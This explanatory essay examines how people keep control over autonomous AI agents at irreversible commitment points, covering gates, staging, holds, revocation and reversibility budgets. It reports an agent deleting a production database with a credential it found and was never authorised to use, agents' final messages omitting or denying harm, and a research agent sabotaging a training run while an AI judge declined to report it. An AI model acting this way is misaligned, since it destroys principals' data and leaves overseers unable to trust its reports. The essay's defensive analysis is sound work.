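# Oversight Capabilities an Autonomous AI Agent Must Retain at Irreversible Action Points

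## From a delegated task to a lasting effect

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act on other systems. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition in which the model itself chooses which tools the program calls and bases its next step on what they return. Companies use agents to write and deploy code, sort mail, run cloud servers and make payments. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it works for. Most of an agent's work is easy to correct, since a person can rewrite a bad draft or reverse a bad edit. But a deleted database or a completed bank transfer may be impossible or very hard to reverse, so oversight of such actions has to work before the effect becomes final.

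That oversight depends on five powers. Refusal means withholding a proposed action. Revocation means withdrawing an agent's authority so that the agent can no longer use it. Interruption means halting a running agent and bringing it to a safe state. Escalation means pausing an action and passing the decision to a person with authority over it. Auditing means keeping a record from which others can reconstruct what an agent did and on whose authority.

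### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car-rental businesses with software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, about thirty hours later, before anyone knew whether the data would be recovered. Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* later gave the side of Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database. The two accounts agree on the sequence of events but differ on some important details.

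The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane had given it a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing. There it ran into a credential mismatch and chose to clear it by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database on Railway. Crane had not asked for any deletion. Escalation would have been easiest at this point, because Crane was at his computer, as he told Aquino (2026) in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*. One question to him would probably have ended the matter.

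The agent needed a credential to delete the volume. It searched for one and found an API token (a string of characters that a program uses in place of a password) in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. If PocketOS had revoked it between those jobs, the token would not have worked when the agent found it.

The agent could have refused here too, by not using the credential it had found. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) bases its scoring on the difference between finding a credential and using it. An agent that searches credential stores after its user's token has failed commits no violation if it uses only what it was given. In a constructed counterexample, the agent exports and uses a colleague's token from a file marked "do not share", which is scored as a severe violation. The PocketOS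 case is harder because the token was Crane's own, though Crane had never authorized its use for deletion.

The agent then sent Railway a single command, volumeDelete. Railway's server checked the token, found it valid and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Aquino reports that the volume had the same name in staging and production, and the agent later said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A gate on Railway's side, meaning a check outside the model that a proposed action must pass, could have refused the command or held it for a person to approve. A person had almost no chance to interrupt the agent, because the whole incident took nine seconds. Crane, who was watching, understood what had happened only when he got texts about failing systems. Railway held deletions made through its dashboard for 48 hours, but carried out those requested through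 the API at once.

The backups appeared to be lost with the volume, because Railway kept volume backups inside the same volume. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, rental customers arrived to collect cars, but the businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

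Auditing could not have saved the volume, but it affects what anyone can conclude afterwards. Crane asked the agent why it had acted, and treats its answer, a list of the rules it had broken, as a written confession. The answer is weak evidence because a model asked for an explanation will produce a plausible one, and the rule quoted in this answer forbids destructive commands in git, a version-control tool, and does not mention cloud storage. Agents' final messages can also omit or deny harm, as they did in 77 of 136 harmful sessions in tests by Wang and colleagues of agents running Gemini 3.5 Flash.

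On 27 April Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware, in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026), described the restoration as apparently complete. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data", that the backups had only looked unavailable in the interface, and that Railway keeps off-site disaster copies regardless of what its customers configure. PocketOS could not have counted on any of this. In a Railway support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee told another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Railway has since given API deletions the same 48-hour delay as dashboard deletions, and it now also delays the deletion of backups.

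Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway offered narrower tokens. Crane wrote that every token carried full power over the account. Abdelwahab replied that tokens could be limited to one workspace or one project, but conceded that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. In both versions, a token made for managing domains could destroy a database.

Incidents like the one at PocketOS have happened elsewhere. Wang and colleagues collected 253 reports of agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026. Of the 72 they studied that had caused real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker, and the most common harm was data loss. The team then rebuilt 96 incidents offline, nearly all with a control version designed to remove only the hazard identified in the report. Agents built on five current models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard present,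 and in at most 1% without it. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could run 63 of the rebuilt incidents and caused harm in 12% of those sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models.

Those rates come from simulations with one simple set of agent software, and commercial products may behave differently. In tests of ten destructive scenarios, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code each caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, all in the same scenario. Differences between scenarios explained 75% of the variance in harm and differences between models 2%, which may be the more useful result for anyone designing oversight.

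### How an instruction becomes an effect

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, describe an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is all the software around the model, which selects the model's input, carries out its actions, stores its progress and checks results. Together they run a loop in which the agent observes its surroundings, updates its record of the task, chooses and takes a step, and adjusts to the result. A fixed script does not revise its behaviour when its observations change.

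To illustrate the loop, suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent matches each incoming invoice to an order and a delivery, prepares a transfer, and releases it to the bank. The finance manager, acting for the company as principal, has told the agent to pay matching invoices of up to €10,000 each into bank accounts already on file.

On Monday the manager types an instruction to pay the week's invoices. The harness adds the instruction to the model's input, along with the standing rules and a description of the available tools. The model produces a plan and then a first tool call, a short structured text that names an operation and its details, such as "open the invoice inbox". The harness runs the operation and returns the result to the model as its next observation. After several rounds the model has matched an invoice for €8,400 and produces a call to release the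 payment.

So far the model has only generated text, and no money has moved. The harness has to read that text, attach the company's bank credential and send a request, and the bank has to accept the request and execute it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes this division of labour as the model proposing, the harness mediating and the environment changing. The paper represents the system as S = (M, H, E, U), for model, harness, environment and the user or institution that delegates authority. The formula excludes people whom the action affects, since they may have delegated nothing. They include the drivers waiting for their cars that Saturday and a supplier whose payment goes to the wrong account.

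The bank in this example is a sink, the service that makes an effect lasting. The commitment point is the last moment on the path to the sink when the system can still withhold the effect. The company can correct a wrong match in its own books and discard a prepared transfer, but once the transfer is released, reversing it may require the bank's help or the recipient's goodwill.

Real deployments are heading this way. Aquino cites a 2026 IBM study in which 60% of organisations planned to have agents coordinate workflows across functions including finance and procurement. Ten of the 199 incidents that Wang and colleagues judged eligible for replication already involve payments or trading. In one, an agent sent about $441,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet, and the hazard was a token amount in the wrong unit. None of the five current models tested on a rebuilt version repeated the mistake, but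 Llama-3.1-8B, an older and smaller model, did.

### Capability, permission and authority

An agent's capability, permission and delegated authority are separate. Capability is what the agent can do, given its model's skill and the tools in its reach. Permission is what other services will accept from the credentials it holds or can find. Delegated authority, or authority for short, is what the principal meant to allow. For the payments agent, the three are whether it can send a transfer, whether the bank will accept it and whether the company meant to allow it.

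| | PocketOS's coding agent | The payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Search files; write a valid deletion command | Read invoices; compose and submit transfers |
| Permission | Any operation in the company's Railway account | Any transfer, of any size, from the company's bank account |
| Authority | A routine task in staging | Matched invoices up to €10,000, paid to accounts on file |

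None of them implies the others. Zhu and Cai point out that a model can reason well without having authority to act, and that a weak model can hold broad credentials. In the PocketOS loss, the agent had permission but not authority. Railway's server checked whether the token was valid but could not check what Crane wanted.

The gap is often wide because credentials are easily left exposed. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. It found that 53% of the servers relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, a system through which a user grants an application limited access. A fixed key works for whoever holds it, including an agent that finds it while doing something else.

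Written rules are not enough either. In *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use PocketOS as an example to argue that a policy or prompt is not a boundary if the agent can still carry out the forbidden action with the credentials available to it.

Narrowing an agent's permission to match its authority helps a great deal, but it does not solve the whole problem. A token limited to domain settings would have saved PocketOS's volume, but other cases are harder to prevent this way. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers at an unnamed company who had switched off approval prompts on agents that could reach production databases. Two of the agents deleted tables there. The deletions were authorised and did no harm, because the developers had made the tables temporarily for debugging and meant to rebuild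 them. However, nothing in the controls would have distinguished a scratch table from a critical one. This is a single anonymised case from a security firm and cannot show how common the arrangement is, but the same problem applies to payments. An agent that pays suppliers needs a credential that can pay suppliers, and no setting on that credential can establish whether a particular invoice is genuine.

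Authority can also be unclear. Salomon and colleagues call it the mandate, and would infer it from the user's instructions, work tickets, company policy and approved exceptions. This evidence may support the agent's authority to take a given action, contradict it or leave it unknown. In their view, unknown authority calls for review and should not automatically count as a violation. The payments agent faces such a case when an invoice matches its order but lists new bank details.

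### Where a power can sit

Each of the five powers can be implemented in the model, in the surrounding software or in the organisation. The payments agent's model might decline to pay the invoice that lists new bank details. If it does not, a gate in the surrounding software could compare the account number with the supplier file and block the transfer if they don't match. The company could also require a second employee to approve any change of account, whatever the software does.

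If the model's own refusal is the only safeguard, it works only when the model notices the danger, and Wang and colleagues found that the model often does not. In 64 of the 164 harmful sessions they examined from two models, the agent had already read a tool output that showed the hazard, but its own text never mentioned the hazard before it acted. Software checks do not depend on the model noticing the danger, but they also miss some harmful actions. With checks such as allowlists and spending caps in place, each of the five models caused harm in 3 to 7 of roughly 150 sessions. When the researchers varied the scenarios to get around the checks, the figure rose to between 7 and 30 of about 70, mostly because a check matched the form of an action and the new scenario changed only that form.

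Despite their differences, Crane and Abdelwahab both want more of the protection outside the model. Crane calls system prompts advisory and wants enforcement in the token system and the API. Railway's delay on deletions is one such protection, and it works whatever the agent was trying to do. But it still depends on someone noticing the pending deletion within 48 hours, knowing that it is wrong and having the authority to cancel it. The payments agent's company similarly needs someone who can withdraw the bank credential when the finance manager is away.

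## Irreversible actions and commitment points

Suppose the payments agent receives an invoice for €8,400 that matches an order but lists new bank details that belong to a fraudster. The agent plans the payment at 9:00 on Monday. An employee approves the new details at 11:00, the harness releases the transfer at 11:20, and the real supplier asks for its money on Thursday. If the bank executes transfers immediately, the commitment point is 11:20, the last moment when the company can withhold the payment.

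The plan at 9:00 changes nothing at the bank, so correcting it takes almost no effort. The approval at 11:00 comes before the payment is released, and the situation can change in between: the supplier might report the fraud, or the finance manager might withdraw the agent's authority. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for staging agents' actions, allows for such changes in its definition of commitment. A side effect commits at time t when it becomes durable or externally visible and can no longer be rolled back automatically. It must satisfy the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy as they stand at t, even if they have changed since the approval. Thursday's discovery comes too late to prevent anything. A safeguard that relies on someone noticing the mistake works only if that person can notice it before 11:20.

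Chen and colleagues count an external effect as committed once the software dispatches it. This works for a company's payment if the bank executes transfers immediately. But if the bank queues transfers until 16:00 and accepts cancellations until then, the company can still stop the payment after dispatch, so the commitment point is 16:00. To find the commitment point, the company has to know how the bank behaves, which the agent's logs may not show. Often nothing marks the moment. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) note in *Designing for Doubt* that an agent that goes ahead despite missing information typically leaves no record of what it assumed and no pause in which a person could step in.

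### Degrees of reversibility

Even easily corrected actions have commitment points. An action is more irreversible the less people can do to correct it after that point. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981), an early account of database transactions, separates "protected" actions, which a system can undo if a transaction fails, from "real" ones, such as dispensing cash, which it cannot. Gray's remedy for a mistake in a committed transaction was a compensating transaction, such as another payment to an employee who was underpaid. Recent work on agents uses similar categories, which can be reduced to four degrees of reversibility.

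| Degree | What people can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undo | Apply an exact inverse | Switching a setting back |
| Restore | Write back a complete earlier copy | Recovering an overwritten file |
| Compensate | Take a further action that leaves an acceptable result at a known cost | Cancelling a hotel booking for a fee |
| None | Nothing, or nothing at a bearable cost | A customer list in a stranger's hands |

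A backup does not guarantee restoration. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the principal can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Experiments show that restoring an intact copy of a file can cause new damage. In eight tests that simulated an agent's edit followed by a second writer's change, restoring the saved copy erased the second writer's work every time. A merge that removed only the agent's edit kept the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but left the decision to a person when both had changed the same line. In Git, the documented command for undoing the agent's commit removed a colleague's newer commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

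Saved copies also have limits. *Parallax* (2026) describes a design that takes a snapshot before every file deletion, overwrite or database write, but notes that snapshots cannot undo sent emails or changes at third-party services. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that saving an agent's own state takes more resources as its context grows. When several agents work at once, rolling one back may also require coordinating with the others.

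Compensation is weaker than restoration. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that compensation is a separate operation that needs its own permissions, can fail and may leave some consequences in place. An "undo" button can hide all of this, so the interface in *Task-State Governance* (2026) previews a rollback and marks the effects it cannot automatically compensate for.

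### Five test cases

A sent email shows why the tool's name is not enough to classify an action. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classes a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class the deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Each view suits some emails. A correction repairs nearly all the harm from a wrong meeting time, but none of the harm from a customer list sent to the wrong address. Both messages have the same commitment point, which is when the mail server accepts them for delivery.

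Deleting a volume that has backups has at least two effects, each with its own commitment point. The service goes down when the volume is deleted, but the data are lost only when the last usable copy is gone, which may be much later or never. Restoring last night's backup at noon still loses the morning's bookings. If only the hosting provider can restore the data, as with PocketOS, the customer does not meet Waghmare and Sufi's second condition, so the deletion counts as hard to recover from.

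Zhai and colleagues treat a settled financial transaction as irreversible. Whether a payer can get money back depends largely on the institutions around the payment. A newsletter from the software vendor TinyFish gives the example of billing errors on US credit cards, which the card issuer must resolve within two billing cycles and at most 90 days. But a purchasing agent that orders the wrong item within its authority may not have caused a billing error, so this process may not apply. The wholesaler's bank transfer is even harder to recover if the recipient is a fraudster, who has no reason to return the money.

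Signing a contract makes it binding, but a contract can also be made without a signature. Gray, who traces the idea of a transaction to contract law, observes that a handshake or a nod can make a deal binding. An agent that negotiates by email might therefore commit its company by accepting an offer in an ordinary message. A gate on the signing tool alone would not catch this. Once committed, the company usually has to negotiate its way out, pay, or go to court.

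Disclosing data is irreversible because no later action can make the recipient forget it. A tool that appears only to read can also disclose data, because a request for a web page can carry private data in the address. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent sessions to find where different gates would have paused for approval. A gate that paused only for writes would have covered 18 of 29 identifiable attack actions. A gate that also treated web requests as possible leaks, once the agent had read data, would have covered all 29. Across 1,209 harmless sessions, it would have added only nine pauses to the simpler gate's 1,895. The recordings came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a replay cannot show how people would have answered the approval requests.

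### Moving the commitment point

Zhai and colleagues prove that once an action conflicts with what the user now wants, no algorithm can fully satisfy the user without compensating for that action. If compensation is impossible, the user can't be fully satisfied. The result follows almost directly from their definitions, but it is useful in practice because it shows that better planning can only make wrong actions rarer. Making them easier to reverse requires changing the tools or the workflow. Several designs help by giving the company more time to stop an action before it takes effect.

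In a staged write, the agent writes to a draft instead of the official record. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, explain that this makes an otherwise irreversible write reversible until someone promotes the draft. Staging is simple where the system of record already supports drafts. Elsewhere, the organisation has to build its own staging layer and accept some delay.

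Chen and colleagues' Cordon extends staging to a whole task. It makes file changes in a shadow copy, holds outgoing messages in an outbox, and checks the combined result before applying or sending anything. In one test, an agent ran a cleanup command inside a folder it was allowed to change. The staged result showed more deletions than the policy permitted, so Cordon discarded them all. Cordon stopped violations in all 45 test workflows, compared with 14 for checks modelled on existing defences. The team built those workflows around risks that span several steps, so the advantage may be smaller on simpler failures.

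Holding back an email works much better than sending it and compensating afterward. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) reports 500 trials in which a workflow failed or changed course and its email should not have been sent. The paper's system, which holds each email until the task commits, sent none. A system that relied on compensation sent 400. In 500 matching trials where the email was valid, both systems delivered every email.

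Staging has drawbacks. An agent whose email is held in an outbox receives only a notice that the message is queued, so it cannot continue work that depends on the reply. Cordon copies the working files before it runs a command, which takes longer as the workspace grows. It also cannot roll back changes made through channels it does not control, so it must either block tools that use those channels or record that they fall outside its protection.

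Two-phase commit is for tasks whose effects should happen together or not at all. A coordinator sends each system involved a request to prepare its change and guarantee that it can complete it. If every system does so, the coordinator instructs them all to commit. Otherwise, they all discard the change. The coordinator's decision is therefore the task's single commitment point. The drawback is that each system must keep its change ready, and often lock the affected records, while it waits for the others.

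The method also requires support from every system involved, and Mohammadi and colleagues say ordinary web services and mail servers do not provide it. Suppose the payments agent must pay two suppliers through two banks that do not support the method. The first payment may go through and the second fail. The company's software can then retry the second payment, stop, and record what happened, but it cannot recall the first.

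A holding period delays an approved effect for a fixed time, during which someone can cancel it. The legal scholar Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, gives a rationale for accepting such a delay. He argues that when regulators do not know how likely or how large an irreversible harm is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. For the wholesaler, the option costs whatever money it loses through the delay. A hold is worthwhile only if someone is likely to find the error before it ends, and a one-day hold would not have stopped a fraud that came to light on Thursday. A company can hold payments in its own queue even if its bank offers no delay. But holding does not suit actions that lose their value if they come late, such as blocking an attack on a network.

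Soft deletion, which Railway now also applies to deletions requested through its API, hides data immediately and erases it later. The provider pays for the extra storage, and the delay can conflict with a duty to erase something quickly, such as a leaked password or personal data that someone has asked the company to remove. Soft deletion gives no protection if the agent also has permission to permanently erase the hidden data. It also doesn't prevent an outage, because an application may fail as soon as its database is hidden.

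### Irreversibility that builds up

Gates that check each action separately can miss harm that accumulates. Suppose an agent frees storage by deleting one of four old backups each night. The first three deletions do little harm because another copy remains, but the fourth leaves none. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe a related problem in long tasks, where an early irreversible step limits later corrections and the agent may base further steps on an assumption it never checked.

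Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, a proposal for governing military AI agents, addresses accumulation with an irreversibility budget. Each action a has a score ι(a) between 0, for fully reversible, and 1, for fully irreversible. After t actions, the agent has consumed

C(t) = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(aₜ).

When C(t) reaches the budget B, the agent must pause until a person reauthorises it.

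The formula counts only actions that the agent has already executed. With a budget B of 1.0 and four actions that score 0.3 each, the total is 0.9 after three actions, so the agent would execute the fourth and reach 1.2 before pausing. A safer rule would add the next action's score first and pause if C(t) + ι(aₜ₊₁) would reach B.

| Action | Total before | Total if it runs | Check on executed total | Check on projected total |
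|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | Runs | Runs |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Runs | Runs |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Runs | Runs |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.2 | Runs, then the agent pauses | The agent pauses first |

Sahoo's rule pauses the agent only after the fourth action has passed its commitment point. Sahoo requires the agent to show its planned actions and their projected consumption, so an attentive operator could step in earlier, but the automatic pause does not use the projection. An agent that runs several actions in parallel would also need to count those still in progress. Otherwise, each could pass the check separately and together they could exceed the budget.

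A budget also does little to control single grave actions. In Sahoo's worked scenario, each of eight surveillance drones has a budget of 5.0, and the group shares a budget of 25.0 so that the drones cannot use their combined 40.0 without a pause. Transmitting authorisation to release a weapon is Sahoo's example of an action that scores 1, so doing it once would not trigger a pause under a drone's individual budget. Such actions need a separate rule. Under Waghmare and Sufi's default policy, an agent asks before each action that is hard to recover from and never takes an irreversible one autonomously.

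### Who sets the scores

In Sahoo's framework, developers build the classification and the accounting, and procurement agencies verify that the scores are accurate and that nothing can bypass the budget. Commanders set the budget for each mission and decide whether to replenish it, while national regulators set standards for how developers classify actions. At the wholesaler, the finance manager might set the budget, and someone other than the agent's supplier might check the scores. Sahoo acknowledges that the framework's measures still need calibration against real data.

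People may find it hard to agree on the scores. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility classes for 536 tools, and one of them then reviewed a sample. Of the 148 ratings in the review, 75 matched the draft and 67 were higher. The review was not independent, because the reviewer was a coauthor and mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed. Waghmare and Sufi also derived classes from the safety hints that tool makers publish, and these differed from the draft for 118 of 481 tools. Using the hints instead of the draft classes would have removed an approval requirement for 20 tools and added one for 41.

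The consequences of a scoring error depend on whether the score is too low or too high. Suppose the actions in the example should score 0.3 but the company has listed them at 0.1. Even with the projected check, nine actions run before the agent pauses, and the true total is 2.7. If the company lists them at 0.5, the agent pauses before the second action and a person has to answer an unnecessary request. Classification errors can also cause a staging system to fail. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately misclassified the email in their trials, 300 of the 500 invalid messages went out.

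Waghmare and Sufi limit the danger by treating any unclassified tool as irreversible unless trusted information supports a lower class. *POLAR* (2026) instead calculates a graded reversibility score from an ontology, a structured description of how actions and objects relate. This makes an action's cost and side effects easier to inspect before the agent takes it, but the score depends on the accuracy of that description.

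A deeper problem with scoring actions alone is that the scores ignore what earlier actions have done. In the example of the four backups, if every deletion scores 0.1, the agent can delete all four copies and use only 0.4 of its budget. The last deletion should score near 1, but only because the other three copies are already gone. Sahoo's formula scores the action and has no term for the state of the system. A company could fix this case by having the gate count the remaining copies, but it would have to know in advance that copies were what mattered.

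### Whether the category has an edge

Every action is irreversible in some respect. A refunded payment still leaves the payer without the money for a week, and reading a file uses time that nobody can get back. In *Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2010) accepts that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time flows one way, and describes two more specific ways to understand the concept. The first is based on option value, the benefit of keeping choices open while the future is uncertain. The second concerns losses that are different in kind, or even unique. Holding the €8,400 transfer for a day has option value, although money is replaceable. A patient whose medical history has become public has arguably suffered a loss of the second kind, which money cannot fully compensate for.

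The objection gives a company deciding where to put a gate a reason to be specific. Whether an action is irreversible is unclear until someone names the effect, who would have to reverse it, by when and at what cost. Even then, some boundaries are matters of convention. Waghmare and Sufi class a file change by whether the principal can recover the file, even if the change also sends someone a notification. A reviewer who counts the notification will choose a higher class, and both classifications can be consistent with the facts.

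*From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) uses "reversible" in another sense. Under its definition, a group of agents is reversible if a supervisor can withdraw the group's ability to produce a given effect, keep that ability withdrawn as the agents adapt, and later restore useful cooperation. A delivery system could meet this definition even though stopping future deliveries would not undo past ones.

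The wholesaler could therefore set its own threshold, such as treating a payment as irreversible if its staff cannot recover the full amount within two working days without the recipient's consent. Another company could reasonably choose five days. Under either rule, the transfer to the fraudster would be irreversible, while a correction in the company's own books would be reversible.

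## Why oversight should persist at commitment points

A company delegates supplier payments to an agent so that its finance manager no longer has to check every transfer. Keeping the power to stop a transfer at the last moment gives back some of that saving. The case for keeping it anyway has four premises:

1. Some effects of delegated work are beyond repair once they happen.
2. Agents sometimes act outside their authority, or on authority that has lapsed.
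3. Only a control that takes effect before the commitment point can prevent such an effect.
4. Whoever answers for an effect should be able to prevent it.

If all four are true, effective powers to prevent these effects must remain after delegation. This means that some control can still withhold a payment the company did not authorise, and that the people who answer for the company's payments decide how that control works. A person does not have to approve every payment.

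### Paying for the damage afterwards

A company does not have to prevent every loss that someone else will reimburse. If an insurer refunds €8,400 sent to a fraudster, the company has its money back even though the transfer was irreversible. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) credits insurance with limiting losses and compensating third parties in industries from shipping to nuclear power. The prospect of liability may also prevent some harm. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) summarises legal scholars' argument that companies will design safer products if they have to pay for the harm their AI causes.

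*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that settles claims automatically. An agent's provider registers a promise, for example that the agent will email only people on a list, and puts money in escrow on a blockchain. Software records the agent's tool calls so that any later change to the record can be detected. A user who suspects a breach posts a bond and files a claim. An independent verifier then checks the record, and if the agent broke the promise, the escrow pays a sum the provider set in advance. The escrow also pays if the provider fails to produce a valid record within three days.

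This could be better than what customers get now. Hua and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. But in tests on three benchmarks, the system detected a violation in only 63.6% of the runs that contained one. The figure rose to 79.8% when the team changed the agents' software to record approvals and other key facts as structured data. The system covers only rules that a program can check. Only someone registered for the session can claim, so an unregistered customer whose details the agent sent to a stranger would get nothing.

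Money cannot restore some losses, such as a patient's privacy, and compensation comes too late to prevent any loss. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) distinguishes who pays after a failure from what prevents the action. Liability helps prevent the action only if it leads the company to install controls beforehand. Insurance can weaken that incentive, because a company that expects its insurer to pay may take less care. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns of this danger unless liability depends on factors such as whether the company verified the agent's constraints.

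Insurers are not yet putting much pressure on companies to oversee their agents. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, most of the risk from agents sits unpriced in existing cyber and general liability policies. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

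The objection succeeds for small financial losses. The wholesaler could reasonably let its agent pay a €40 invoice without a hold and insure against the occasional mistake.

### Agents that make fewer mistakes than their reviewers

PocketOS's agent acted outside its authority when it deleted a volume. An agent can also act on authority that has been withdrawn, as when a finance manager revokes permission at 11:10 and the agent releases a payment at 11:20. As models improve, such failures may become rare enough that a tired reviewer makes more mistakes than the agent. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, accepts that many AI systems will outperform many people on many tasks.

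A reviewer can be less accurate than the agent and still be useful. Suppose the agent prepares 1,000 payments of €8,400 and gets five wrong. The reviewer catches three of the five but also holds up 20 correct payments. The reviewer has made 22 mistakes to the agent's five, but has saved the company €25,200. Leaving aside the reviewer's wages, review is worth it if a needless delay costs less than €1,260 on average. If the agent improved to one wrong payment in 1,000 and the reviewer still caught three-fifths of errors, that figure would fall to €252. The objection is therefore partly right, because the case for having a person check routine payments weakens as the agent improves.

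The calculation also assumes that the reviewer notices things the agent missed, so adding a second model achieves little if both models have the same blind spot. DeBardeleben describes simulations by Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed. An AI judge read the record and declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection.

Greater skill does not solve the problem of lapsed authority. However well the agent matches invoices, it cannot tell from them that the manager withdrew its permission ten minutes ago. *Artificial Id* (2026) therefore argues that an agent's authority should be independently revocable. Circumstances and behaviour can both change after someone issues a credential, so good behaviour in training is not enough to justify continued access.

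An agent's skill does not give it the right to decide. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) uses the philosopher David Estlund's term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring authority from superior knowledge. For example, an agent might choose better suppliers than a manager would, but if the company has asked it only to pay the existing suppliers, it has no authority to replace them.

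### Judgement exercised in advance

By definition, prevention has to happen before the commitment point, but people dispute whether anyone's judgement must be available at that moment. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that a principal can exercise much of that judgement earlier.

Their example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. Approving each reply would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and reviewing only overall patterns is too coarse to protect everything she cares about. They propose that she write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It states the work's purposes, what the agent may and may not do, the considerations that should guide it when the rules do not settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back to her. She then reviews what the agent did and revises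 the agenda. She might find, for instance, that the agent had a good reason for declining each meeting but turned away mostly students, whom she has a duty to supervise.

This account shows that a person does not have to be present at every commitment point, but a control is still needed there, because a written rule prevents nothing unless something applies it to the action in time. Baum and colleagues likewise call anticipatory oversight a complement to intervention while the agent is running, and their agenda relies partly on outside mechanisms, such as sandboxes and monitors, to enforce anticipatory oversight.

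The method is also less suited to irreversible actions than to the example, where the head of the research group can apologise to her students and rearrange the meetings. But with an agenda that improves through inspection, people would discover a missing rule about bank details only after the first payment had gone to a fraudster.

*Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) makes the broader criticism that rules written in advance cannot govern systems that act faster than their overseers, and that an investigation finished in 2027 cannot undo what happened in 2025. It is right about investigations but overstates the problem with rules. A spending cap written in January still blocks an oversized payment in June, however fast the agent works. Advance rules fail mainly in unforeseen situations, and a company can prepare for some of these with a rule that pauses any irreversible action the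 other rules do not cover.

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that agendas and inspection schedules can give the appearance of control when nobody is exercising it. They also hold that an organisation should postpone using a high-risk agent if current technology cannot support this kind of oversight.

### When there is no time to ask

The premise that people should be able to prevent what they answer for rests partly on fairness. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) warns that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge", absorbing the blame for failures that no overseer could realistically have prevented. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) repeats a similar warning by the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish about "moral crumple zones".

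*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) also makes a legal argument for oversight. It argues that published incidents have made unauthorised, irreversible actions by agents a foreseeable harm, so a responsible director could not approve an agent without measures that limit its authority and let the company revoke it. This is the paper's reading of negligence law, not a court ruling.

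But some actions happen too fast for anyone to prevent, and sometimes the delay itself causes the irreversible harm. An implanted defibrillator shocks a dangerously irregular heart without a doctor's approval, because the patient could die waiting for it. A fault on a power grid can spread before an operator has read the alarm. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, divide the work on critical infrastructure as follows:

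| Task | The machine's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a grid within milliseconds; stopping electrical failures from spreading | Acts alone, within preset limits | None during routine operation; engineers build in limits and fallbacks beforehand |
| Steady-state operation and predictive maintenance | Acts under supervision | Monitor, and override or take control if necessary |
| Restoring or reconfiguring a service | Waits for approval before acting | Approve or reject each high-consequence action |
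| Crises and disaster recovery | Works within the limits people set | Set goals, safety limits and thresholds for escalation |

The paper divides control between people and machines according to how much time there is and how serious a mistake would be. A machine balances the grid because people are physically too slow. A person must approve the restoration of service after a failure, because there is usually time to think and a mistake can cause major physical or social harm. People handle crises because a crisis may be unlike anything in the system's training, although the paper notes that stress and information overload also impair human judgement. The scheme draws on existing research and safety standards, and the paper does not test it.

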